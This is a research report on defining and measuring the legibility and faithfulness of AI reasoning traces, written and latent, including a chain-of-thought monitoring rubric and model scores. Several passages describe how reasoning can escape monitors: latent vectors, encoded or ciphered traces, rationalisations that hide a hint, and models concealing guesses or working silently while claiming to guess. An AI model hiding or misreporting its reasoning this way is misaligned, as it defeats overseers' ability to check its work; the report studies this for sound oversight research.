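# Defining and Measuring the Legibility of Reasoning in Text and Latent Form

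## Reasoning traces in text and in continuous states

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions by making these predictions one after another. On harder problems, many current models produce intermediate work before they answer. A reasoning trace is whatever a model produces between reading the question and giving the answer, and its legibility is the degree to which it lets an outsider understand how the model got there. Until recently almost every trace was text, but since late 2024 researchers have also trained models whose traces are short series of vectors (lists of numbers).

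A person can check the arithmetic in a written trace by reading it. To check a series of vectors, they need a tool that turns the numbers into something understandable and a way to verify that the tool's output is accurate.

### How a model writes a chain-of-thought

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the research on latent reasoning still uses GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding table turns each input token into a vector, which in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it, and a further calculation transforms the result. A hidden state is the vector at a given position, taken partway through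 the stack or at its end. The last hidden state, which is the output of the final layer, matters most in what follows.

To produce text, the model has to get from that vector back to a token. This is the unembedding step. An unembedding matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each token by multiplying its row with the last hidden state $h_t$ at the current position $t$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

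$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the input and repeats the calculation for the next position.

A chain-of-thought is what comes out when the model runs this loop over intermediate steps before it answers. Let $P$ stand for the prompt, $C = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$ for a written trace of $T$ tokens, and $A = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$ for the answer. The model then generates the trace and the answer with probability

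$$p(C, A \mid P) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid P, c_{<t}) \times \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(a_m \mid P, C, a_{<m})$$

where $c_{<t}$ means all the trace tokens before the $t$-th. The second product shows that the model has both the prompt and the trace available when it generates the answer. Nothing in the formula forces it to use the trace. It could work out the answer from $P$ alone and treat $C$ as decoration, and much of the difficulty in judging written traces comes from this.

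Written steps often help. Each token takes a full pass through the layers, and the output of one pass becomes input to the next, so a long chain allows much deeper computation than a single pass. Generating the chain is slow, however, since reasoning models can produce thousands of tokens for a single question.

### Feeding the vector back

In latent reasoning, a model still feeds the result of each step into the next, but as continuous vectors instead of words. The best-known design is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) developed at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They argued that most tokens in a written chain serve only to make the text fluent, while a few require hard planning, and that a model spends nearly the same computation on every token.

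1. The model reads the prompt, followed by a special marker that opens the latent span.
2. At the marker's position the layers produce a last hidden state in the usual way. The model skips the unembedding step and uses this vector directly as the input for the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go. Call it $z_1$.
3. The layers process $z_1$, with attention to everything before it, and produce another last hidden state, $z_2$, which becomes the next input. This repeats a fixed number of times, typically six.
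4. The inference procedure inserts a second marker that closes the span, and the model returns to generating ordinary tokens, starting with the answer.

The result is a latent trace $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$, where each $z_k$ is a latent state. Some papers call these vectors "continuous thoughts" or "latent tokens". The model generates the answer with probability $p(A \mid P, Z)$, as before but with $Z$ in place of $C$.

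Besides having no words, a latent trace differs from a written one in two ways. First, its length is usually constant. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decided when to stop, found that it worked about as well as a fixed length, and chose the fixed length for simplicity. Two-step and five-step problems therefore both get six vectors, and the number of vectors doesn't indicate how much work a problem took. Second, the trace involves no random choice, so the same prompt always gives the same $Z$, whereas a model can write many different chains for one prompt.

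A model that skips the words can pass on information that a token discards. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary generation as a cycle of decoding and re-embedding. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, such as GPT-2, this cycle in effect replaces the last hidden state with the closest entry in a fixed list of token vectors. A choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens carries at most about 16 bits of information, and the rest of the information in the 768-number hidden state does not reach the next position as input. Coconut passes on the whole vector instead. Hao and colleagues argue that this lets one latent state hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written chain has to commit to one.

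Another family of models has no separate thought positions. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly at each position. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that the model can apply up to 50 such loops. Its intermediate work is held in successive versions of one hidden state, so there are no extra positions to match to written steps.

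### How written steps train a latent trace

Latent reasoning in these designs starts from text. The usual training set for arithmetic is GSM8k-Aug, about 385,000 grade-school word problems that researchers generated by prompting GPT-4. In the version used most often, the solutions contain only short equations such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, with no prose. Researchers who compare latent and written traces on this data are therefore using written traces that are much tidier than the reasoning a commercial chatbot produces.

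Coconut trains a model in stages, starting with complete written solutions. Stage $k$ replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent states, where $c = 2$ for arithmetic. Three such stages give six latent states, and a final stage removes any remaining written steps. The training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) covers only the text after the latent states. As Hao and colleagues point out, this trains the latent states to help predict what follows, rather than to compress the steps they replaced. The model can therefore store something quite different from the missing equation, which is one reason not to assume what a latent state contains.

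The staged training was essential. On GSM8k, the collection of word problems from which GSM8k-Aug derives, Coconut on GPT-2 answered 34.1% of test problems correctly, compared with 16.5% for a model that answers immediately and 42.9% for one that writes out its steps. A version trained only on the final stage scored 14.4%, no better than the model that answers immediately.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed the staging for the remaining gap, on the grounds that a model can forget what it learned in one stage during the next. CODI runs the same loop as Coconut at inference, except that a small two-layer network transforms each latent state before it goes back in. Its training is different. One model plays two roles. As "teacher" it learns to generate the written steps and the answer, and as "student" it produces six latent states and then the answer. A third term in the loss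 pulls the two together at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \text{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

Here $h^l$ is the hidden state of that token at layer $l$, $M$ is the number of layers (not the answer length above), and sg ("stop gradient") means that this term adjusts only the student's side. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because it comes immediately before the answer, so its hidden state should already reflect the preceding steps. They leave the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it, and the hidden state would then reflect the copying.

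On GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy, close to the 44.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for written steps, and took 0.062 seconds per problem instead of 0.17. Without the loss term that aligns the student with the teacher, accuracy fell to 24.5%. On Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, CODI scored 55.6%, below the 61.6% for written steps.

Neither method tells the model which latent state should hold which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, traced a practical failure to this. When they lengthened Coconut's latent trace, accuracy at first rose and then collapsed, to 12.5% at the worst point. The latent states in the failed models had become nearly identical to one another, and the tokens closest to them were mostly numbers, with the plus and minus signs almost gone. Their remedy is a second language model, the auxiliary decoder, which receives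 the single vector $z_k$ and must generate the written step $s_k$ from it. The added loss is

$$\text{step loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$$

where $p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the whole of step $k$, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the step's tokens one after another. The decoder sees no prompt and no other latent state, so the error shrinks only to the extent that $z_k$ itself carries the content of step $k$. Developers drop the decoder once training ends, which keeps the model as fast as before, but anyone who keeps a copy can use it to turn latent states into equations. With this addition Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 rose from 36.6% to 44.8% in Wei and colleagues' tests.

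*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) still uses Coconut as a baseline. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that produces all its latent blocks in parallel and learns each block from a written step.

### What the latent states look like as words

SIM-CoT comes with its own decoder, but most latent reasoning models do not, and researchers usually begin with a simpler tool called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. It applies the unembedding step, which is skipped during latent reasoning, to a latent state. The result, $\text{softmax}(W z_k)$, ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches the vector. The method needs no training and runs on any model whose weights are available. However, it can only return single tokens, so a long number or a phrase that takes several tokens has no entry of its own. It also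 misses anything that the vector stores in a direction unrelated to the vocabulary.

To build a probe, a researcher decides in advance on one fact to look for, collects hidden states from many examples labelled with that fact, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, for example, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained probes to detect whether a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. A probe can detect information that has no counterpart in the model's vocabulary. On its own, though, a successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it.

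*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example of what vocabulary projection returns. The problem asks how long Carmen spent on puzzles over a weekend if she solved 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution in the dataset has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small produced six latent states and then the correct answer, 70. The table lists the written steps beside some of the ten best-matching tokens for each latent state.

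| Vector | Best match | Other tokens in the top ten | Related part of the written trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 | the numbers in 10 × 3 |
| $z_2$ | 30 | 20, 300 | the result, 30 |
| $z_3$ | end-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" | none |
| $z_4$ | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 | the numbers in 5 × 8 |
| $z_5$ | 40 | 44, 4 | the result, 40 |
| $z_6$ | answer marker | 30, 332 | one of the numbers in 30 + 40 |
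| final output of the span | 70 | 74, 370 | the result, 70 |

The "answer marker" is a string of symbols that the model has learned to print just before its final answer. The last row is a seventh vector, which the layers compute from $z_6$. The model never feeds it back, because the closing marker takes the next position. Dilgren and Wiegreffe number the vectors from 0 to 6, so their "Latent 0" is $z_1$ here.

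The match with the written solution is striking but looser than it first appears. A reader who already knows the solution can pick out 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40. A reader who does not would see an answer marker at the top of three of the six columns, a vector whose nearest words include "whereas", and several numbers that play no part in the problem. The multiplication signs are also missing, as operators usually are in projections of latent states, so the reader has to infer that 5 and 8 were multiplied.

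Dilgren and Wiegreffe chose this problem to illustrate a successful search, so it does not show how often such searches succeed. They also caution that their encouraging results may be an artefact of training on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning without text to imitate might store its steps in a form that vocabulary projection cannot detect. The evidence so far comes mostly from small models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama, and the studies of larger models, by Wei and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, stop at eight billion parameters.

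### Why people want to read the trace

Suppose the model had answered 55 to Carmen's problem. A reader could quickly tell from a written trace whether the model had counted five sudokus instead of eight (30 + 25) or made some other mistake, but with a latent trace the reader would see only the answer.

The same concern applies to behaviour that matters more than arithmetic. Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought, or have another model read them, to look for signs that a system is exploiting a loophole or pursuing something its users did not ask for. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, described this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Latent reasoning is one of the things that could end it. Ferreira and colleagues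 note that someone monitoring a latent model has to fall back on probes or turning the vectors into text, and both require access to the model's internals, which ordinary users of a commercial system do not have.

Replacing written reasoning with continuous states loses less insight into a model's reasoning if the text was a poor guide to begin with. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should assume by default that multi-step reasoning takes place mainly in a model's hidden states, and that a written chain gives only a partial view of it. Wang offers this as a working hypothesis for ordinary settings and grants that written steps can carry the reasoning where a task forces a model to depend on them. An equation such as 5 × 8 = 40 can be readable and still leave out something the answer depended on, make no difference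 to the answer, or misdescribe how the model arrived at it. Readability, completeness, causal relevance and faithfulness therefore need separate tests, whether the trace is text or continuous states.

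## Four properties that a trace can have or lack

The written solution to Carmen's problem has three lines: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A model could use these lines to reach 70, or it could write the same lines after recalling the answer from its training data or doing the sums inside its layers. Researchers have several terms for these differences, and they don't all use them the same way.

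### The definitions

As before, $P$ is the prompt, $C$ a written trace (or $Z$, a latent one) and $A$ the answer.

A trace $C$ is *readable* if a stated reader, given only $C$ and stated aids, can correctly restate its content. An aid might be a dictionary, a decryption key or, for a latent trace, a decoder. This condition does not involve $P$ or $A$, so a trace can be perfectly readable and still reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

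A trace is *complete* if it contains everything that the answer depended on. The matching condition is

$$p(A \mid P, C) = p(A \mid C)$$

The condition is that a reader who has seen the trace cannot predict the model's answer any better by also seeing the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses an equivalent condition. A trace that ends by stating the answer passes automatically, so the test is informative only for the steps before that line. The condition is also weaker than the definition in words. If the prompt influences the answer only through the trace, the condition holds even when the trace never mentions the part of the prompt that influenced it.

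A trace is *causally relevant* if changing it changes the answer:

$$p(A \mid P, C') \neq p(A \mid P, C) \quad \text{for some replacement trace } C'$$

The experimenter keeps the prompt and replaces the model's trace with $C'$. Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can establish from transcripts that the answer depends on the trace, because a trace may match the answer perfectly while the model works from the prompt alone. One strange replacement that changes the answer would be enough to satisfy the condition, so experimenters measure how often and how much the answer changes, and under which replacements.

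A trace is *faithful* if every statement in $C$ about how the model got from $P$ to $A$ is true of the computation that took place. A line such as 5 × 8 = 40 counts as such a statement, because in a worked solution it implies that the model multiplied 5 by 8 and used 40 in later steps. If a model wrote 5 × 8 = 45, used the 45 and answered 75, its trace would be faithful despite the arithmetic error. This condition has no equation, because researchers have no agreed way to write out a model's computation as a list of facts to compare the statements with.

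All four properties come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued this for faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and a yes-or-no test will reject every explanation. They asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

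### Which properties depend on a reader

Readability always depends on the reader. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call it legibility and judge it by whether a human with the same language skills as the person who typed the prompt could follow the trace. By that standard, a clear Chinese trace for an English question is illegible, though a bilingual colleague would follow it easily.

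The condition above defines completeness by the model's own behaviour, which $p$ describes. Replacing $p$ with a reader's predictions gives a second version, which depends on what that reader can work out from the trace. Emmons and colleagues use this second version and call it coverage. They ask whether a human with the user's level of expertise could follow the trace to the same output without adding any non-trivial steps. An expert can fill more gaps than a beginner, so a terse proof may be complete for a mathematician but not for a pupil. Jia and colleagues use a separate language model as the reader when they estimate how well a trace determines the answer, so that the model under test doesn't assess its own trace.

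Whether a trace is causally relevant doesn't depend on a reader. To judge whether it is faithful, someone must first decide what its statements mean, but after that only the model's computation determines whether they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which drew on earlier work on interpretability, is the usual source for the distinction between faithful explanations and merely plausible ones, meaning ones that people find convincing. They argued that human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

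To show how usefulness can mislead, they imagined a tool that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because the sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

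Ordinary language fixes the meaning of written text, but no such convention exists for vectors. Vocabulary projection returned "whereas" as one of the nearest words to a latent state in Carmen's problem, but this doesn't count as a false statement by the model, because the word came from the decoder and a different decoder might have returned something else. Any test of a latent trace's faithfulness therefore tests the vectors and the decoder together, and either could cause a bad result.

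Readers given the same material also differ in ability. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade the analysis of DeepSeek-14B, an open model, on 59 questions about security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades exactly in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately with the original human grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with about 0.15 for the jury.

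In one case the jury accepted an analysis that blamed a memory overflow on null characters inside a string. The explanation was in plain English but technically impossible, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The sample is small, and grading an analysis requires more than understanding it, but the result is still a good reason to specify who the reader is when claiming that a trace is easy to check.

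### Cases that separate the properties

None of the four properties implies any of the others. Five invented variations on Carmen's problem are enough to show this.

*Steps in code.* Suppose a model writes its steps in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "thirty plus forty" becomes "guvegl cyhf sbegl". The model reads this back and answers 70. The trace contains what the answer depended on, an edit to it would change the answer, and its account is true once decoded, but a reader without the key can't understand it. Emmons and colleagues still give an unreadable trace full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds all the necessary steps. A latent trace is unreadable at first in much the same way, but nobody has the key because nobody designed the code.

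A model can recall an answer and then print a derivation of it. Suppose the problem appeared many times in the training data, and the model has memorised that the answer is 70. It prints the three lines of arithmetic and answers 70. A reader would call the trace complete, because no step is missing between the question and the answer. But it is incomplete with respect to the model, because the answer came from a memorised fact that the trace doesn't mention. If the training data had misprinted the answer as 75, the model would have printed the same three lines and answered 75. Editing the lines doesn't change the answer, and the trace falsely implies that the model worked out the sum.

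*An accurate report with no causal role.* Now suppose the model multiplies and adds within its layers as it processes the prompt, and reaches 70 before it writes anything. It then prints the same three lines. If an experimenter changes the written 40 to 45, the answer is still 70, because the model uses the values it computed earlier. The lines are still an accurate report, since the model did compute 30 and 40 and add them.

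*A missing hint.* This time the prompt ends with a remark that Carmen's tutor got 75. The model does its sums in the written trace, but outputs the tutor's figure whenever that figure is less than ten minutes from its own total. It prints the three lines and answers 75. The trace affects the answer, since the model would answer 100 if an experimenter changed the final total to 100. The model carried out every step in the trace. But the trace omits the tutor's remark, and nobody could predict 75 from the trace alone. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a trace unfaithful as well as incomplete.

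*Words as storage.* *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats the tokens of a written trace as the model's only memory between steps. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word between resets. This person would write whatever helped in the next round, including private abbreviations and results without the working, so a bystander who read the board as ordinary prose could easily misunderstand it.

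Their worked example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, with each number calculated from the ones before. A version that stores every number with 10 added (11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52) and subtracts the 10 before each use works just as well. In Carmen's case, a model that did the same would write that the crosswords took 40 minutes and the sudokus took 50, subtract ten from each, and answer 70. Any English speaker can read those times, and the answer depends on them, but they are false.

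Levy and colleagues suspect that real models use much more complex codes than this one. The Catalan example shows that such a code is possible, but not that current models use one.

| Case | Readable | Complete | Causally relevant | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in code | No, without the key | Yes | Yes | Yes, after decoding |
| Derivation after recall | Yes | To a reader, but not of the model | No | No |
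| Accurate report with no causal role | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missing hint | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Words as storage | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows the code | Yes | No, as ordinary English |

The derivation after recall, the accurate report and the missing hint all use identical text. Only experiments on the model could tell them apart.

Real traces contain similar contrasts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) describes a model's long solution to a competition geometry problem, in which the model stopped more than once to check its work. In one check it considered whether it had set up the problem wrong, and in a later one whether it had misplaced a single point. The two checks look equally important to a reader. Du and colleagues had the model continue many times from just before and just after each step, and measured the share of continuations that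 reached its original answer. The check on the setup made no difference to that share, but the check on the point uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Using security questions, Li and colleagues found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's internal activations that was associated with the reasoning step of identifying a vulnerability. Neutralising it while the model worked changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for directions chosen at random. This is modest evidence that the step in the trace corresponds to something the model uses. Yet on the same questions, the jury did no better than a constant answer. A trace can therefore have some connection to the computation and still do little to help a reader judge it.

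### Other names for the same properties

Emmons and colleagues score two of the four properties, readability (which they call legibility) and completeness as a human would judge it (which they call coverage). They set faithfulness aside because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly. They assume causal relevance rather than testing each trace for it. They score only difficult tasks that the model solved, reasoning that a model can't solve such tasks without writing out its steps. Their coverage score also partly measures faithfulness. If a model admits in its trace that it guessed at random on a multiple-choice question, the trace gets full marks because the admission accurately reflects the absence of reasoning.

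Jia and colleagues require three things of a faithful trace. Sufficiency means that the trace narrows down the answer, completeness means that the prompt adds nothing further, and necessity is their word for causal relevance. They describe the three as logically independent, but sufficiency and completeness are not quite independent. A trace that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete, because the prompt has none left to remove. A complete trace can still be insufficient. If a model answers at random, the prompt adds nothing, but the trace doesn't narrow down the answer either. In practice the two scores can diverge because Jia and colleagues estimate them with different models. None of the three requires the statements in a trace to be true, and the trace with ten added to each number is both complete and necessary.

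The work on latent traces has its own vocabulary. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, name four properties and prove that no three of them imply the fourth. Readability is not among them. They exclude interpretability on purpose, as "a property of an observer", and note that the vectors that work best for the model may be opaque to people. Their four properties are:

- Causality: the vectors can replace the written steps without changing the probabilities of the text that follows.
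- Minimality: the vectors keep what the output needs and drop the rest, such as Carmen's name.
- Separability: problems with different answers get distinguishable vectors, so nine sudokus must not look like eight.
- Stability: differently worded solutions with the same meaning get the same vector, and where the model wavers between answers, the vector preserves the spread.

Causality in this sense is closer to completeness than to causal relevance, though it is easy to confuse with the latter. It concerns whether the vectors contain the information that was in the text.

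Li and colleagues also distinguish four properties, but theirs cover both the model and the person or system overseeing it. Visibility means that an outsider has access to some trace. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the model's activations encode the content of a step and that this encoding causally contributes to the output. Localizability means that an experimenter can isolate a compact mechanism inside the model. Monitorability means that a given monitor can detect a given behaviour better than a simple baseline. They also point out that outsiders often see a provider's summary instead of the raw trace. A summary may leave out hedging and backtracking, so a finding about the raw text may not apply to what users read.

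The broadest use of "faithfulness" comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. For them a faithful trace is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, which means a simplified but accurate account of the factors that mattered and how they fit together. They break this down into four requirements, which they call desiderata:

- Causal relevance: each step must do some work. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step fails.
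- Causal dependence: the conclusion must rest on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor behind it.
- Completeness: the trace must disclose all the critical causal factors, though not every internal calculation.
- Soundness: the steps must meet accepted standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Their example of a failure of causal dependence is a question about the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step, present it as the result of adding the sides, and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from.

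Soundness is better kept separate from the other three properties, because a trace can accurately record a mistake, as it did when the model wrote 5 × 8 = 45 and then used the 45. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but they later call all four properties jointly necessary.

| Source | Readability | Completeness | Causal relevance | Faithfulness | Further terms |
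|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | readability | – | – | faithfulness | plausibility |
| Emmons and colleagues | legibility | coverage | assumed on hard tasks | set aside | – |
| Jia and colleagues | – | completeness, sufficiency | necessity | all three together | – |
| Seddik and Fard | excluded | causality (nearest match) | – | – | minimality, separability, stability |
| Li and colleagues | – | – | part of mechanistic faithfulness | mechanistic faithfulness | visibility, localizability, monitorability |
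| Barez and colleagues | – | completeness | causal relevance, causal dependence | all four desiderata together | soundness |

Other work uses "faithfulness" in still more ways. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. They also list evaluations that measure correctness, calling a trace faithful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

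*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), about robot-control models that reason before they act, separates mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions to assess, from behavioural faithfulness, which a researcher can assess from traces alone. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but measures a slightly different property, simulatability. A predictor sees the model's trace and answer for one input, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered input. A trace could help the predictor without being true.

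### Broad and narrow faithfulness

These differences matter most in a case like the missing hint, where every step in the trace took place but the trace leaves out something that decided the answer. Such a trace is unfaithful in the broad sense of Barez and colleagues, but faithful and incomplete in the narrow sense, which covers only whether what the trace contains is true.

A practical argument for the broad use is that readers assume an explanation contains the main reasons, so one that omits the main reason misleads them even if every sentence in it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system misclassifies a cyclist as a static sign. The car's trace includes a statement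 that there are no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault.

They also consider the objection that this standard is too strict, since people rationalise their decisions too. They reply that a person's account can often be checked against other evidence, that training can push a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way they can't inspect a human mind. The strength of the last point depends on the inspection tools, which they acknowledge often scale poorly.

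*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues for the narrow use. On this view, an explanation in ordinary language is compressed and shouldn't be expected to contain every influence on the answer, particularly when developers don't train models to write down every internal step. A trace has enough detail if it lets an observer reproduce the model's prediction. Experiments that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it may therefore count a trace as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

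The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues ask only for the critical factors, not every internal calculation. They still disagree about whether a step-by-step derivation implies that nothing else mattered. If it does, a trace that leaves out the tutor's remark is false; otherwise, the trace is true but incomplete. A trace that explicitly stated that the model had ignored the tutor would be unfaithful in either sense.

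The broad use of "unfaithful" also hides what went wrong, because it covers failures that reduce trust by different amounts. Barez and colleagues themselves call a trace that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading, while they describe one that leaves out an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false" and still useful with some checking.

The argument for separate terms is stronger for latent traces. An experimenter can test whether a latent trace is complete or causally relevant without turning it into words, but needs a decoder to produce an account before testing whether that account is true. If "faithfulness" covered all three properties, every result would depend on the choice of decoder. The rest of this report therefore uses "faithful" only to mean that a trace's account is true, and treats completeness and causal relevance as separate properties.

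In the narrow sense of faithfulness, a trace that consists only of dots can't be unfaithful, because it contains no false statements, but a reader learns nothing from it. A claim that a trace is faithful therefore means little without some measure of how complete the trace is.

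## Rating the readability of written traces

The most direct way to measure readability is to give people a trace and ask what they understood. Developers who want to score thousands of traces use a language model as the reader instead. They give it each trace with a rubric that describes what each score means, and the model returns a number. The score depends on the rubric's wording and on which model does the rating.

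### The Google DeepMind rubric

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a rubric of this kind, with its full prompt, in October 2025. Their rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, receives the task, the trace and the final answer. It returns a short justification and two whole-number scores from 0 to 4, one for readability and one for coverage (completeness as a human would judge it).

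| Score | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with small pieces that make sense | A few of the relevant steps |
| 2 | Partly understandable, or a mix of languages | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with a few difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
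| 4 | Easy to follow throughout, in the language of the prompt | All of the steps |

Emmons and colleagues judge readability by whether the person who typed the prompt could follow the trace, because they expect that person to be the first to look at it. They assume this reader has no translation software or other aids. The rater doesn't deduct points for wrong turns or confused thinking that the reader could follow.

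The prompt includes worked examples, most of them about finding the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that names the Pythagorean theorem and does the arithmetic scores 4 for both readability and coverage. The equations alone, without the theorem's name, score 4 for readability and 3 for coverage, so the equation-only solutions in GSM8k-Aug would probably lose a point for coverage too. A trace about clouds shaped like 9+16 and a bird that sings about the number 5 scores 2 on both scales.

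Emmons and colleagues exclude wrong answers as well as easy tasks, because hard questions sometimes confuse a model, and scoring the messy traces that result would partly measure its ability. A model that admits to guessing gets the full coverage score. This avoids false alarms, but a model could work out the answer silently and claim to have guessed. They accept this risk for a test of default behaviour and advise developers to check that claimed guesses are rare.

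### How they checked the rater

The researchers began with one chemistry problem and a good trace for it, then made worse versions of the trace by hand. Some versions replaced the explanation with flowery or nonsensical language, and others left out more and more of the derivation. The researchers revised the rater's prompt until its scores on these cases matched the ones they expected, so the match is only weak evidence that the rater works.

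A larger test used correct answers to hard questions. The researchers damaged readability by encoding traces in Base64 (which turns text into strings of letters and digits) or ROT13, or by having Gemini rewrite them in an invented language, swap words for random ones, or change language every few words. Readability scores fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%, depending on the damage. They damaged coverage by deleting random paragraphs, removing an important step or emptying the trace. Coverage scores dropped, but the remaining text often kept its high readability score.

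The rater can therefore detect severe damage of the kinds simulated in the tests. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that models might become illegible in ways they didn't simulate, in which case the scores would be too high. The tests also compare the rater's scores with its designers' expectations, not with the judgments of a panel of human readers.

### Scores for five models

They then rated traces from five models on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and AIME (a mathematics competition). The percentages are average scores divided by four. They repeated the rating with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own traces.

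| Model | Readability, Pro as rater | Readability, Flash as rater | Coverage, Pro as rater | Coverage, Flash as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 | 99.72 | 99.38 | 99.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 | 99.89 | 97.89 | 98.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 | 99.59 | 96.71 | 96.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 | 97.84 | 98.14 | 96.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 | 93.61 | 95.27 | 94.04 |

No trace scored below 2 for readability. The rater mostly complained about repetitive or convoluted reasoning, and also noted R1's occasional switches into Chinese. On coverage, the rater flagged GPT-OSS answers that nothing in the trace supported, and Qwen3 traces in which the model seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

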